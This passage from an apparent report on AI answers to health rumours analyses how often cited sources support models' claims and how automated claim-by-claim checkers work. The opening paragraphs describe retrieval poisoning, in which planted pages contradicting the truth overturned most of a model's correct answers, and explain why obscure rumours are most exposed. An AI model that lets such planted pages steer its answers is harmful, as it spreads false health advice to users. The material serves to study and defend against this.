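The fall in GPT-4.1's score means that harmful pages overturned at least 58% of the model's correct answers, so *f* was about 0.58. The researchers chose pages that contradicted the truth, so *d* was 1 whenever the model knew the right answer. Ordinary search results on a familiar subject mostly agree with the model, which learned from similar pages. If the two disagreed on 5% of questions (an invented figure), retrieval would change only about 3% of answers.

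Unlike an ordinary page, a planted page is written to contradict the accepted answer, so it can have a large effect on the reply. A page on an obscure subject can also have a large effect, since the model may have no answer of its own. For example, if a user asks about a rumour concerning one clinic's vaccines, the model may base its whole reply on the page it retrieves.

The sceptical view is therefore plausible for old myths but unreliable for new rumours. Poor sources also remain a risk, because a model that appears to ignore its sources on most questions may still follow a bad one on the few where its answer depends on them.

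This account is an inference from separate experiments, which used different models and prompts. The studies described so far don't measure *d* for real health rumours. A developer could estimate *d* by having the model answer each post from memory before giving it any documents, as CLEAR does, and counting how often the answer changes afterwards.

### Citations in other systems

SourceCheckup, described by Wu and colleagues in *Nature Communications* in 2025, automatically checks whether the web pages a language model cites support its medical statements. Half or more of the responses were not fully supported, according to the summary in *Verifiable by Construction* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026). *When fluency outpaces provenance* adds that working links did not ensure full support, even in systems with retrieval.

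That measure is demanding, because a response fails if it contains one unsupported statement. Xu and colleagues found that 11.0% of 98,020 individual claims in AI Overviews lacked consistent support. That looks much better than SourceCheckup's result, but it counts claims rather than whole responses, and 58% of the overviews contained at least one such claim.

The gap between Xu and colleagues' 11% and Agnoli and colleagues' 43% also has several likely causes. Agnoli and colleagues used longer and harder questions and a stricter checker. They tested each statement only against the pages attached to it, as a reader would by clicking the link beside a sentence. Xu and colleagues accepted support from any page cited in the overview, even in vague terms.

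Xu and colleagues found that 94.8% of health claims were consistent with the sources, the highest share among the 19 subjects. That figure comes from only 74 overviews of trending searches, so it is weak evidence about answers to the detailed questions people ask about their own health.

*Sources of Truth* (2026) covers 1,140 answers to mental health questions. ChatGPT gave no citation in 14.5% of its answers, Google's AI Overviews in 7.1% and Perplexity in 0.3%. ChatGPT averaged 32 links per answer in English, but a few answers with very many links raised that average, and the typical answer had about ten. These figures don't show whether any of the links supported the text.

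Zhang and colleagues made the most detailed recent measurements, testing 14 models on a vetted collection of four US guidelines on heart disease and diabetes. The models answered 222 questions and had to follow every claim with an exact quotation. The researchers then checked whether the quotations supported every detail of each claim. When a quotation supported only part of a claim, a model searched the guideline sections already in the prompt for the missing evidence.

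| Model | Claims with an exact quotation | Fully supported by quotations | Fully supported after the extra search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 99.1% | 78.3% | 92.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 75.6% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0% | 73.5% | 92.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 37.1% | 85.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.9% | 33.1% | 88.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5% | 24.9% | 38.6% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 36.3% | 13.2% | 29.3% |

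For most of the stronger models, the main fault was quoting too little of the source to support the whole claim. Claude Opus 5, for example, wrote that a patient should be told about taking low-dose aspirin from 12 weeks of pregnancy to reduce the risk of pre-eclampsia, but its quotation covered only the dose and the purpose, not when to start. Less often, models overstated the strength of a recommendation or applied it to too many people. Quotations that contradicted the claim were extremely rare.

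Differences in sentence length explain part of the gap between models, because each extra detail needs support. But Claude Opus 5 still scored below GPT-5.4 on sentences of similar length. A prompt that explicitly required support for every point improved most models' results, so developers should at least include that instruction.

Most of what the stronger models wrote was in the text supplied to them. This is some evidence that they don't ignore documents, although they may have known the guidelines already. The test also favoured the models, since the guidelines contained the answers.

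### Why a bad citation is worse in a rebuttal

Rebuttals use evidence to persuade people to give up a belief. The reader most likely to open a cited link is someone who disagrees, perhaps the person who posted the claim. If the page doesn't support the sentence that cites it, that reader has a good reason to reject the whole reply, even if every word is true. They can also post a screenshot of the mismatch and claim it proves that health agencies invent their evidence.

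Agnoli and colleagues cite research showing that people trust answers with citations more and rarely check an AI Overview against its sources. An irrelevant link therefore makes a mistake more convincing to readers who don't open it. *When fluency outpaces provenance* points out that checking takes time, language skills and medical knowledge that many people lack. DeVerna and colleagues warn that errors in fluent prose seldom lead to complaints, so the publisher may never learn about them.

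Bad citations also weaken one of the best arguments for a vetted collection, which is that staff can trace a mistake to a document and correct it. If the model answered from memory, correcting the document may not change the answer. After an agency revises its guidance, the system might repeat the old advice with a link to the new page. Staff can test for this by changing a passage in a private copy of the collection and seeing whether the answer changes.

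### Checking one statement at a time

DeVerna and colleagues argue that agencies can't review the millions of different replies a system might produce, so much of the checking has to be automatic. *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* describes the need to validate, trace and correct each claim separately. Take this invented reply to the bird flu rumour: "The US is producing 4.8 million doses of bird flu vaccine, and they will be ready by spring." A checker might handle it in four steps:

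1. A model splits the sentence into two claims, one about the number of doses and one about the date. It replaces "they" with "the bird flu vaccine doses" so that the second claim makes sense alone.
2. Software downloads the page cited for the sentence and divides it into overlapping sections, because a long page may not fit into the checking model.
3. The checking model compares each claim with each section. It finds the 4.8 million doses but no mention of spring.
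4. The system deletes the claim about spring, looks for another source or sends the draft to a member of staff.

Mistakes can enter at every step. Xu and colleagues used a model to split overviews into claims. Two people reviewed the results for 100 overviews and found that fewer than 2% of the extracted claims were wrong, but that the model had missed about 17% of the facts, so any errors in those facts would go unchecked.

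Pages also change or block automated access. Fewer than half the claims in Xu and colleagues' climate category appeared to have support, mainly because weather sites had updated their forecasts before the software read them. The researchers also skipped social media pages. If those pages had supported every affected claim, the overall rate of unsupported claims would have been 5.3%, not 11.0%. A publisher can avoid the problem of changing pages by saving the text the model used.

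The measured level of support also depends on how much text counts as one statement. Agnoli and colleagues counted a paragraph as supported if at least half of its factual sentences were, so a paragraph with one supported sentence and one invented sentence would pass. It is safer to check every claim in a rebuttal.

The checking model also makes mistakes, but researchers can correct an overall rate if they know how often. Human coders reviewed 100 of HallOumi's verdicts. HallOumi had accepted 76.1% of the statements that the coders considered supported (its sensitivity) and rejected 90.9% of those they considered unsupported (its specificity). Agnoli and colleagues used this formula:

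corrected rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

With their figures, this is (0.471 + 0.909 − 1) / (0.761 + 0.909 − 1), or 0.567. The confidence interval is wide because the coders reviewed few statements.

The correction works for a total, but it can't identify which verdicts were wrong. If an agency used HallOumi to filter 100 statements, of which 57 had support, it would keep about 43 of the supported statements and 4 of the others. The share with support would rise from 57% to about 92%, but the agency would lose roughly a quarter of its supported statements. A person reviewing the rejected statements could recover some of these. Newer checkers may do better. The one that Zhang and colleagues used agreed with two human reviewers about as well as the reviewers agreed with each other (a kappa of 0.81 to 0.86).

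Even a perfect checker of this kind would pass an accurate summary of a mistaken page, because it would test only whether the source supports the answer. A separate check for truth can catch some false statements. Zhao and colleagues had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro search the web for evidence on each claim, and counted an error only when both models labeled it wrong. Compared with a manual review of 100 responses, this method had a false positive rate of 5.8% and a false negative rate of 3.2%. However, both models could make the same mistake if most of the pages they found were wrong.
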